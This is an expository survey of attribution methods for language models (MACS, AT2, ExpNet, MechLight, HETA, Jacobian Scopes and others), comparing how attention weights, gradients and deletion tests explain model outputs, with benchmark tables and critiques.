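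Cᵢ = Πₗ (0.8 · maxₕ aᵢ⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾ + 0.2)

The 0.2 keeps a token's score from falling to zero when one layer doesn't attend to it. In a four-layer model, a token whose largest weight is 0.5 in every layer scores 0.6⁴ = 0.13. A token whose largest weight is 0.9 in two layers and 0 in the other two scores 0.92² × 0.2² = 0.03, although its average is almost as high. MACS gives high scores to tokens that at least one head attends to strongly in every layer. Unlike rollout, it doesn't trace how information moves between positions, so it relies on each position still representing its own token in the upper layers.

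Lan and colleagues tested MACS on Llama 3.1 8B with 350 questions whose answers appear word for word in a passage. They measured how highly a method ranks the answer's words in the passage, on a scale up to 1. They also compared the model's responses after masking the lowest-ranked tokens with its responses after masking the highest-ranked ones, where a larger gap is better. They measured speed and memory use on a separate task, summarising news articles.

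| Method | Locating the answer | Masking gap | Tokens per second | Peak memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – | 7.46 | 16.1 |
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 | – | – |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | 3.04 | 42.6 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 | 1.66 | 16.3 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | 3.49 | 24.1 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | 5.69 | 18.0 |

AtMan suppresses the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, extends LRP with rules for the parts of a transformer. It needs a backward pass. On the masking test, the difference between AttnLRP and MACS is well within the margin of error. Rollout was hardly better than random at locating the answer, even though it starts from the same attention weights as MACS. How a method combines the weights can therefore matter more than whether it uses anything besides attention.

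Taking the largest weight across heads instead of the average raised the score for locating the answer from 0.570 to 0.601, and using the constant of 0.2 raised it from 0.546 to 0.601. In almost 98% of cases, MACS ranked the answer words highest at a step before the model began to write the answer, so it does not just detect a word being copied.

However, finding an answer in a passage suits attention because, as in word alignment for translation, there is a definite place in the text for the model to look. Lan and colleagues also left special tokens out of the ranking, so the start token could not rank first. Like raw attention, MACS has no target output. It is an open question whether it would do as well on a task like sentiment classification, where evidence can count against the output.

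### AT2: learning which heads to rely on

All of these methods apply a formula fixed in advance. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead used deletion experiments to learn how much weight to give each attention head. They call their method AT2, for Attribution with Attention.

Their starting point was that some heads are more informative than others. In one example, the language model Phi-3.5-mini reads a report on a football game and writes that a kicker made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to these three numbers in the report. Two other heads attend to parts of the text that seem unrelated, and when attention is averaged over all heads, a seemingly arbitrary token ranks first.

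Averaging attention weights across heads can mislead. Suppose one head gives two tokens weights of (0.7, 0.3) and another gives them (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.4, 0.6), which favours the second token. But if only the first head affects the response, the scores should be (0.7, 0.3), which favour the first. In a weighted sum of the heads, the first token scores higher whenever the first head's coefficient is more than twice the second's. The attention weights alone don't show which coefficients are right, so AT2 gets them from deletions.

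The user divides the relevant part of the input into sources s₁ … sₙ, which can be tokens, sentences or whole passages. The aim is to score each source for its influence on a response Y, or on one sentence of it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a source as influential if removing it makes the response much less probable.

For each training example, they make 32 random selections of sources to delete, where each source has a probability of one half of being deleted. They delete a source by hiding its tokens from every head in every layer. For each selection, they record f(v), the probability that the model still gives to Y, where v is a list with a 1 for every source that remains and a 0 for every deleted one.

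**The score.** For each head h in layer ℓ, they add up the attention weights on the tokens of a source and average the sum over the tokens of the response. The source's score is

τᵢ = Σ θₗₕ · Attn(sᵢ)ₗₕ

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers, and θₗₕ is the one coefficient learned for that head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so AT2 learns 1,024 numbers for it. The coefficients can be negative, in which case attention from that head counts against a source.

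**Training.** When some sources are deleted, the sum of the remaining sources' scores is used to predict how probable the response still is. The coefficients start out equal, which is equivalent to averaging the heads, and training adjusts them to maximize the correlation between the predictions and the measured probabilities (converted to log-odds). Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 examples per training set, with 32 deletions per example, for a total of 64,000 forward passes.

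LIME has to fit a new linear model to each text, whereas AT2 learns a coefficient for each head and then applies those coefficients to every text without any more deletions.

### How AT2 performed

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the response after deleting the k highest-scoring sources:

log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without the top k)

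They set k to 5. This measure checks only the top of the ranking, while the linear datamodeling score also checks the rest. It is computed by deleting random sets of sources many times and taking the rank correlation between the actual probability of the response after each deletion and the summed scores of the remaining sources. For instance, if a method scores three sentences 3, 1 and 0.5, it predicts that the response is more probable with only the first sentence (3) than with only the other two (1.5).

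They applied these measures to two tasks, with 400 examples from each dataset:

- **Context attribution** asks which parts of a supplied text a model used in its response. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summarising news articles and on three question-answering datasets.
- **Thought attribution** asks which parts of a reasoning model's written working influenced its final answer. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on questions that require reasoning about a passage and on questions of opinion about global issues.

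In both tasks, AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and the size of the gradient. It performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many deletions for each text. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, for which averaged attention was quite inaccurate. The attention weights of Phi-3.5-mini therefore contained the information needed for attribution, but averaging them obscured it.

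Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned with single tokens as sources also worked for sentences. The location of the useful heads varied by model. In Phi-3.5-mini the largest coefficients were in the middle layers, but in the other two models they were spread more evenly.

Computing the scores takes less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of one backward pass, even if the program has to recompute the attention weights. The competing method that fits a new model to each text needs at least 32 forward passes for similar quality. Training takes 64,000 passes, so at that rate it saves computation overall only after about 2,000 texts. For someone who wants to explain a single response, per-text deletion takes less computation.

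AT2 leaves out the value vectors and applies the same coefficient to a head's attention to every token, which should be a weakness. It may work anyway because the most misleading attention weights are usually those on attention sinks, and the main sink, the start token, was never among the sources here. It may also help that training can give a small coefficient to a head that attends mostly to tokens that add nothing.

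The evaluation also favours AT2 because both measures delete sources and record the effect, which is what AT2 was trained to predict. Gradients and averaged attention had no such training. LIME had the same advantage in earlier deletion tests. The results show that AT2 is a fast and accurate substitute for deletion, but it has the same problems with redundant evidence and unnatural texts.

### Pruning a context with AT2

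Another test, on HotpotQA, measured whether pruning passages by their influence scores improves a model's answers. Each question in this dataset comes with several passages, of which two contain the answer and most of the others are distractors. Models do substantially better when they get only the two relevant passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had the model answer with all the passages present, scored each passage for its influence on that answer, kept the highest-scoring ones and had the model answer again. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers, and it improved them more than pruning by averaged attention or by a linear model fitted to 32 deletions per question.

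This is useful evidence because it measures whether the answers are correct, which AT2 was not trained for, although its coefficients came from other HotpotQA questions. The result also depends on the first answer having drawn mainly on the right passages. AT2 measures influence, so a distractor that misled the model would get a high score and survive the pruning. The same caution applies to using AT2 scores as citations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that influence a statement from sources that support it, and a reader who checks a citation needs a source that supports the statement.

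### ExpNet: learning from marked words

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) uses human judgements to train a small network, ExpNet, that predicts from BERT's attention weights whether a person would mark a word as important. For each token, ExpNet takes the 24 attention weights between that token and the classification token, one in each direction for each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these into a probability. Training changes only ExpNet's 417 parameters and leaves BERT unchanged.

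Mihaila used three tasks: detecting hate speech, rating the sentiment of film-review sentences and judging whether sentences are grammatical. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of them and used it to explain predictions on the third. The table shows F1 scores for how well the words ExpNet picked matched the words that people had marked.

| Task | ExpNet | Best of 13 other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.473 | 0.396 |
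| Sentiment | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Grammar | 0.468 | 0.356 |

The 13 other methods include LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, rollout and the 2021 rule of Chefer and colleagues, which tied for first among the 13 on sentiment. ExpNet's lead on tasks it had not trained on suggests that the words people consider important correspond to attention patterns that recur across tasks. However, the test measures only agreement with the words people marked, and ExpNet was the one method that had learned from such words.

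The term "human judgement" is also only partly accurate, because people marked the training texts on hate speech but a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked those on sentiment and grammar. For the test on hate speech, ExpNet was trained only on the sentiment and grammar texts, so all of its training marks came from Claude. People marked all of the test texts, but they often disagreed about hate speech, with an agreement score of 0.46 out of 1.

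In defence of this approach, Mihaila argues that deletion tests have no ground truth and use unnatural texts, and that agreement with people is the more principled standard where human understanding matters most. But Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that human judgement should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful. ExpNet illustrates their concern because it trains only on predictions that BERT got right but can explain any prediction. When BERT is wrong, ExpNet may still highlight the words a person would have chosen, which would make the error harder to diagnose.

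AT2 and ExpNet both learn how to combine attention weights, but AT2 learns from how the output changes when words are deleted, while ExpNet learns from the words people mark as important. These can differ, as in the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined, which partly relied on the header word "Posting" to decide whether a post was about atheism. Deleting "Posting" changes the output, so training like AT2's would favour heads that attend to it. People asked to mark the words that show a post is about atheism would choose words like "God" instead, so training like ExpNet's would favour heads that attend to those. A developer looking for the flaw in that classifier would need scores based on deletion.

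## How attention compares with attribution methods on current language models (2025–2026)

The newsgroup classifier gives each post one label, so the output to explain and the input words are both clear. A language model predicts one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Researchers therefore have to decide what to explain before they can compare attention with other methods on such a model.

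### What counts as input and output in generated text

If x is the prompt and y₁ … y_T are the generated tokens, the probability of the whole response is

p(y₁ … y_T | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The generated words "Le chien est" help the model predict "noir", so an attribution method may correctly give them high scores. But someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from needs the method to identify "black".

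Nguyen argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until the researcher states five choices, which together form an "attribution contract":

- **The score.** This is the number to explain, such as a token's probability or its logit (the raw score before the softmax).
- **What stays fixed.** These parts of the input keep their actual values and can't receive attribution.
- **The output.** It can be one token, a passage or the whole response.
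- **The generation process.** Most models write from left to right, but diffusion models do not.
- **The eligible features.** Either the prompt alone can receive scores, or the generated tokens can too.

For a model that writes from left to right, Nguyen describes three common settings.

| Setting | Output explained | Tokens that can receive a score | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | One token | Prompt and earlier generated tokens | What helped the model predict this token? |
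| Prompt-conditioned | One token | Prompt | Which prompt tokens mattered, given what the model had already written? |
| Span-level | Several tokens | Prompt | Which prompt tokens shaped the whole passage? |

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading scores from the first setting as if they came from the second. Suppose a model puts a false statement in a summary, and the scores fall mostly on the summary's preceding words. A developer might conclude that the source document didn't contribute to the error and change how the model generates text, when the cause was a misleading sentence in the document.

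Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, as it answered 120 factual questions. In the local setting, 29% of the total attribution went to the model's own earlier tokens, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt, and 36% to formatting tokens, especially the start token. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens by attribution also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two settings.

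Attention weights can't reflect this difference. Leaving the generated tokens out of a heatmap and rescaling the rest doesn't change the ranking of the prompt tokens.

The choice of score also affected the ranking. Explaining a token's probability and explaining its log probability gave rankings of the prompt tokens with a correlation of only 0.47. Plain gradients would give identical rankings, because ∇p = p · ∇log p and p is the same for every input token. Integrated gradients averages slopes along a path on which p changes, so the rankings can differ.

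The main theoretical advantage of integrated gradients over attention is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the real input. Completeness fails in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The router can switch sub-networks along the path from the baseline to the input, which makes the output jump in a way that gradients don't capture. With 200 points on the path, the scores typically missed the true total by 47%, or by 17% when Nguyen kept the router's choices fixed. The ranking was still useful, because deleting tokens in its order did better than a random order for 91% of the generated tokens.

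### Finding the source of an answer

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested attention on questions for which they knew where the model's answer came from. For example, a model has learned that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, and it then reads a passage that places the club's headquarters in Ankara. The model used the passage if it answers "Ankara" and its memory if it answers "Newport". Other versions of the test use either an irrelevant passage or two passages with different false answers.

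They used five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, and four datasets. The methods were feature ablation, which replaces one token at a time with a padding token, integrated gradients with 10 steps, and two methods based on attention. Both attention methods use the weights of a single head at the moment the model produces its answer, but they choose the head differently:

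- **ATTN** takes the head in the last layer that contributes most to the answer.
- **MechLight** searches every layer for the head that most favours the model's answer a over a competing answer b.

MechLight scores each head by

S = wₐ · r − w_b · r

where r is the head's output, and wₐ and w_b are the vectors that the model uses to compute the logits of the two answers. Since r includes the value vectors, the values help decide which head to use, but the token scores are still plain attention weights.

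The first two rows of the table show how much the five highest scores reduce uncertainty about the source the model used. The last two show the average of 1 divided by the rank each method gives the answer word, so first place counts as 1 and tenth place as 0.1.

| Test | ATTN | MechLight | Integrated gradients | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage or memory, uncertainty removed | about 9% | 16.5% | about 9% | 19.8% |
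| Which of two passages, uncertainty removed | – | 24.9% | – | 17.9% |
| Finding the answer word, one passage | 0.147 | 0.345 | 0.310 | 0.175 |
| Finding the answer word, two passages | 0.162 | 0.526 | 0.436 | – |

ATTN was the worst method at finding the answer word and MechLight was the best, although both show the attention weights of a single head. Choosing the right head therefore mattered more here than choosing between attention and gradients. Earlier results from AT2, which learns how much to rely on each head, also supported this conclusion.

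MechLight has an advantage because it uses the competing answer, which must be known in advance and often isn't in practice. All the methods did worse on long passages, and none removed more than a quarter of the uncertainty about the source. When a long prompt contained two passages, both attention methods tended to favour the first passage, while the other two methods tended to favour the second. This happened even after Sun and colleagues swapped the passages, and they could not tell whether the models or the methods caused it.

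The results differed on comprehensiveness, a standard deletion test. With one passage, ATTN scored best of the four methods on both reported datasets for Qwen2.5-7B, but worst on both for Pythia-6.9B. A method can therefore pick tokens whose removal damages the prediction without finding the word that the model copied. Attention sinks could explain this result, because removing them can disrupt a model.

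Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints this evaluation as a chapter, so it doesn't independently confirm the results. Sun adds an example of an interaction that single-token scores miss, the match between "Rodney" in a claim and "Rodney" in the evidence for it.

### Teaching a student model to translate

Attention did much better in a machine translation test that Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. They reasoned that if an attribution map captures how a trained "teacher" model relates source words to translated words, it should help an untrained "student" model translate.

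They computed maps from two teachers, Marian-MT and the larger mBART, using eight attribution methods. They rescaled each translated word's scores to between 0 and 1, then combined the map with the student encoder's attention scores before the softmax. Each student trained on 220,000 sentence pairs and received maps for the test sentences too. Multiplying the attention scores by the map worked best, and the table shows the BLEU scores for translation into English with this method.

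| Map | Marian-MT, German | Marian-MT, French | Marian-MT, Arabic | mBART, German | mBART, French | mBART, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Attention, averaged over heads and layers | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| Gradient×input, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 59.5 |
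| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 37.5 | 53.5 |
| Gradient norm | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.0 | 54.5 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 32.7 | 48.3 |

Attention and Value Zeroing beat every gradient method in all six columns. Value Zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero, keeps the attention weights fixed, and measures how much the resulting vector changes direction. It resembles the contribution with fixed weights in the three-token example, so a token with a large weight but a very short value vector gets a low score.

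This helps explain the results with mBART, whose attention falls mostly on the last source token for every translated word. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues added the attention map to the student's scores, averaged the two or replaced the scores with the map, German translation scored between 24.2 and 25.0, slightly below the result without any map. The same three operations with Value Zeroing gave 40.4 to 43.4.

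The teacher computed each attribution map from the correct translation, so the student could learn from the map how many tokens the translation had and which source words they related to. The large gains therefore don't mean that attribution maps could improve a real translation system, which wouldn't have the correct translation. Only the differences between methods are informative. Random maps lowered the score, from 25.8 to 23.0 for German, so adding a map did not help by itself.

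A second experiment, in which the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translations, came closer to testing faithfulness. The ranking of methods stayed much the same. For German, attention raised the score from 54.6 to 75.4, and integrated gradients raised it to 67.3.

Even so, the test probably favours attention. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another small transformer to predict each method's maps from the sentence pairs. Maps helped the student more when this model was better at recovering their top three source tokens for each translated word, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 across languages and ways of combining the scores. A map may therefore score well because a transformer can easily produce similar patterns, even if another map describes the teacher more faithfully.

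The choice of layer also affects the scores. Most of the gradient maps came from the first layer, while the attention maps averaged all layers. Computing gradient×input at the last encoder layer instead of the first raised the German score from 33.7 to 37.7, closing about a third of the gap to attention.

Attention maps no longer helped when Nourbakhsh and colleagues put them into the student's cross-attention, which links the translation to the source. Replacing the student's cross-attention scores with the maps cut the German result from 25.8 to 15.7. They suspect that the maps mislead the student when its output uses different words from the correct translation, because the maps follow the correct translation's wording.

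### How much the tasks explain

These results differ partly because the tasks differ. Translation suits attention, as it did in the early alignment grids, because most output words have counterparts in the source. The encoder and decoder are also separate, so the weights linking a translated word to the source don't include the words already generated. In a model like Qwen2.5, each row of weights covers both the prompt and the generated text, and much of the weight may go to an attention sink.

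But copying an answer from a passage also suits attention, as the results for MACS showed. ATTN failed at this task while MechLight succeeded on the same texts, so the choice of attention head must explain much of ATTN's poor result. Testing only one way of extracting attention weights can't show how well attention works in general.

Neither study tests attention on tasks that need signed scores, such as sentiment classification, where it should be weakest. Both also use fairly small models. Sun and colleagues suggest that much larger models may use more heads to find an answer, which would make any single head a less complete explanation.

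### HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, designed a method for models that write from left to right. Besides repeating the 2019 objections to attention weights, they argued that gradients miss effects that appear only when the input changes by more than a tiny amount. For token i and a target token at position T, HETA computes

score = Mᵢ · (βSᵢ + γIᵢ)

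The constants β and γ set the balance between the two terms in brackets, and the three ingredients are:

- **Flow, M.** This is attention rollout to the target position, multiplied by the length of each token's value vector and rescaled so that the scores sum to 1.
- **Curvature, S.** This measures how quickly the slopes themselves change as the token's embedding changes. It comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the target's log-probability, which HETA estimates with random vectors because the full matrix is far too large.
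- **Information, I.** HETA masks the token and measures how far the predicted distribution over the next token moves, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Curvature can reveal an effect that the slope misses. The function f(x) = x² has a slope of 0 at x = 0, but its second derivative is 2, which correctly predicts that moving x to 0.5 raises the output by ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25. However, curvature doesn't solve the saturation problem in the earlier example, 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The slope and curvature are both zero at x = 2, so only the masking term could detect the effect.

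HETA also depends on attention. Pramanik and colleagues say M restricts scores to tokens with a causal path to the target, but every earlier token has such a path because softmax weights are never zero. M therefore mainly reweights the tokens, and a token with a low rollout score can get a low HETA score even if masking it changes the prediction greatly.

To test the method, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 texts, each combining part of a story with a science passage and a question about the science. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking marked the words that support the answer. The score is the share of attribution on those words minus the share on the story.

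| Method | GPT-J | LLaMA | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.52 | −0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.34 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| ReAgent, the best earlier method | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.50 |
| HETA | 4.80 | 5.10 | 4.25 | 4.65 |

HETA ranked first and rollout last among the ten methods on all four models. But the size of HETA's lead can't be interpreted, because its scores are never negative and sum to 1 over the text, so its result could not exceed 1 under the stated definition. The comparison also puts rollout at a disadvantage, because rollout favours early tokens in such models and the story always comes before the science passage. The results show that rollout is a poor choice for this task, but HETA was not compared with a well-chosen attention head.

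Pramanik and colleagues also report that HETA gets better faithfulness scores than other methods on Soft-NC and Soft-NS. Huang and Chan found that these two measures can give a method a better score for keeping more of the text.

### Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, kept to first derivatives of the network but changed the quantity that they explain. Let y be the model's final vector at the current position, from which it computes the logits of all possible next tokens. The Jacobian Jₜ contains the slope of every entry of y with respect to every entry of input token t's embedding. The influence of token t is

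‖vᵀJₜ‖

where v is a direction chosen by the user. The score measures how far a small change to the token can move y in that direction, so it is a sensitivity. One backward pass gives the scores for all input tokens. There are three versions:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the vector that produces the logit of one chosen token. The result is the ordinary gradient norm for that logit.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change to y alters the whole predicted distribution most.
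- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of y itself. Making y longer multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which makes the model more confident, so this version finds the tokens that affect confidence.

Fisher Scope needs an extra step because the natural measure of change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, has a slope of zero at the actual input. It is at its minimum there, since nothing has changed yet. For a small change δ to y, the divergence is approximately

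½ δᵀFδ, with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where W turns y into logits and p holds the predicted probabilities. The direction that Fisher Scope uses is the leading eigenvector of F.

Fisher Scope is useful when several next words would be acceptable. When a Llama model translated Dante, its prediction of "world" depended mainly on the Italian "mondo", and explaining one logit was enough to show this. For a phrase with no word-for-word equivalent, the model spread its probability over several wordings, and Fisher Scope traced the whole distribution back to several source words.

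Liu and colleagues tested the scores on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, which predicted the last word of story passages and translated German into English. They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the better of Fisher and Temperature Scope significantly beat the better of integrated gradients and gradient×input. For Qwen2.5-3B on the story task, the average fall was 1.55 for Temperature Scope, 1.39 for both gradient baselines and 0.29 for random tokens. Many of the other leads were smaller, and choosing the best version after seeing the results somewhat favours the new methods.

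Fisher and Temperature Scope usually did better than methods that explain the correct word's logit, even though they don't use that word at all. Attention weights don't depend on a chosen word either, so this alone may not make them a poor way to rank tokens for such a test. But unlike the Scopes, they don't cover the whole network.

Liu and colleagues argue that attention-based scores can mislead, but their main test includes no attention method, so they infer any advantage over attention from what the methods compute and have not measured it. Their own scores also share some of attention's problems. Temperature Scope gave high influence to the first tokens of a random number series, which they attribute to attention sinks.
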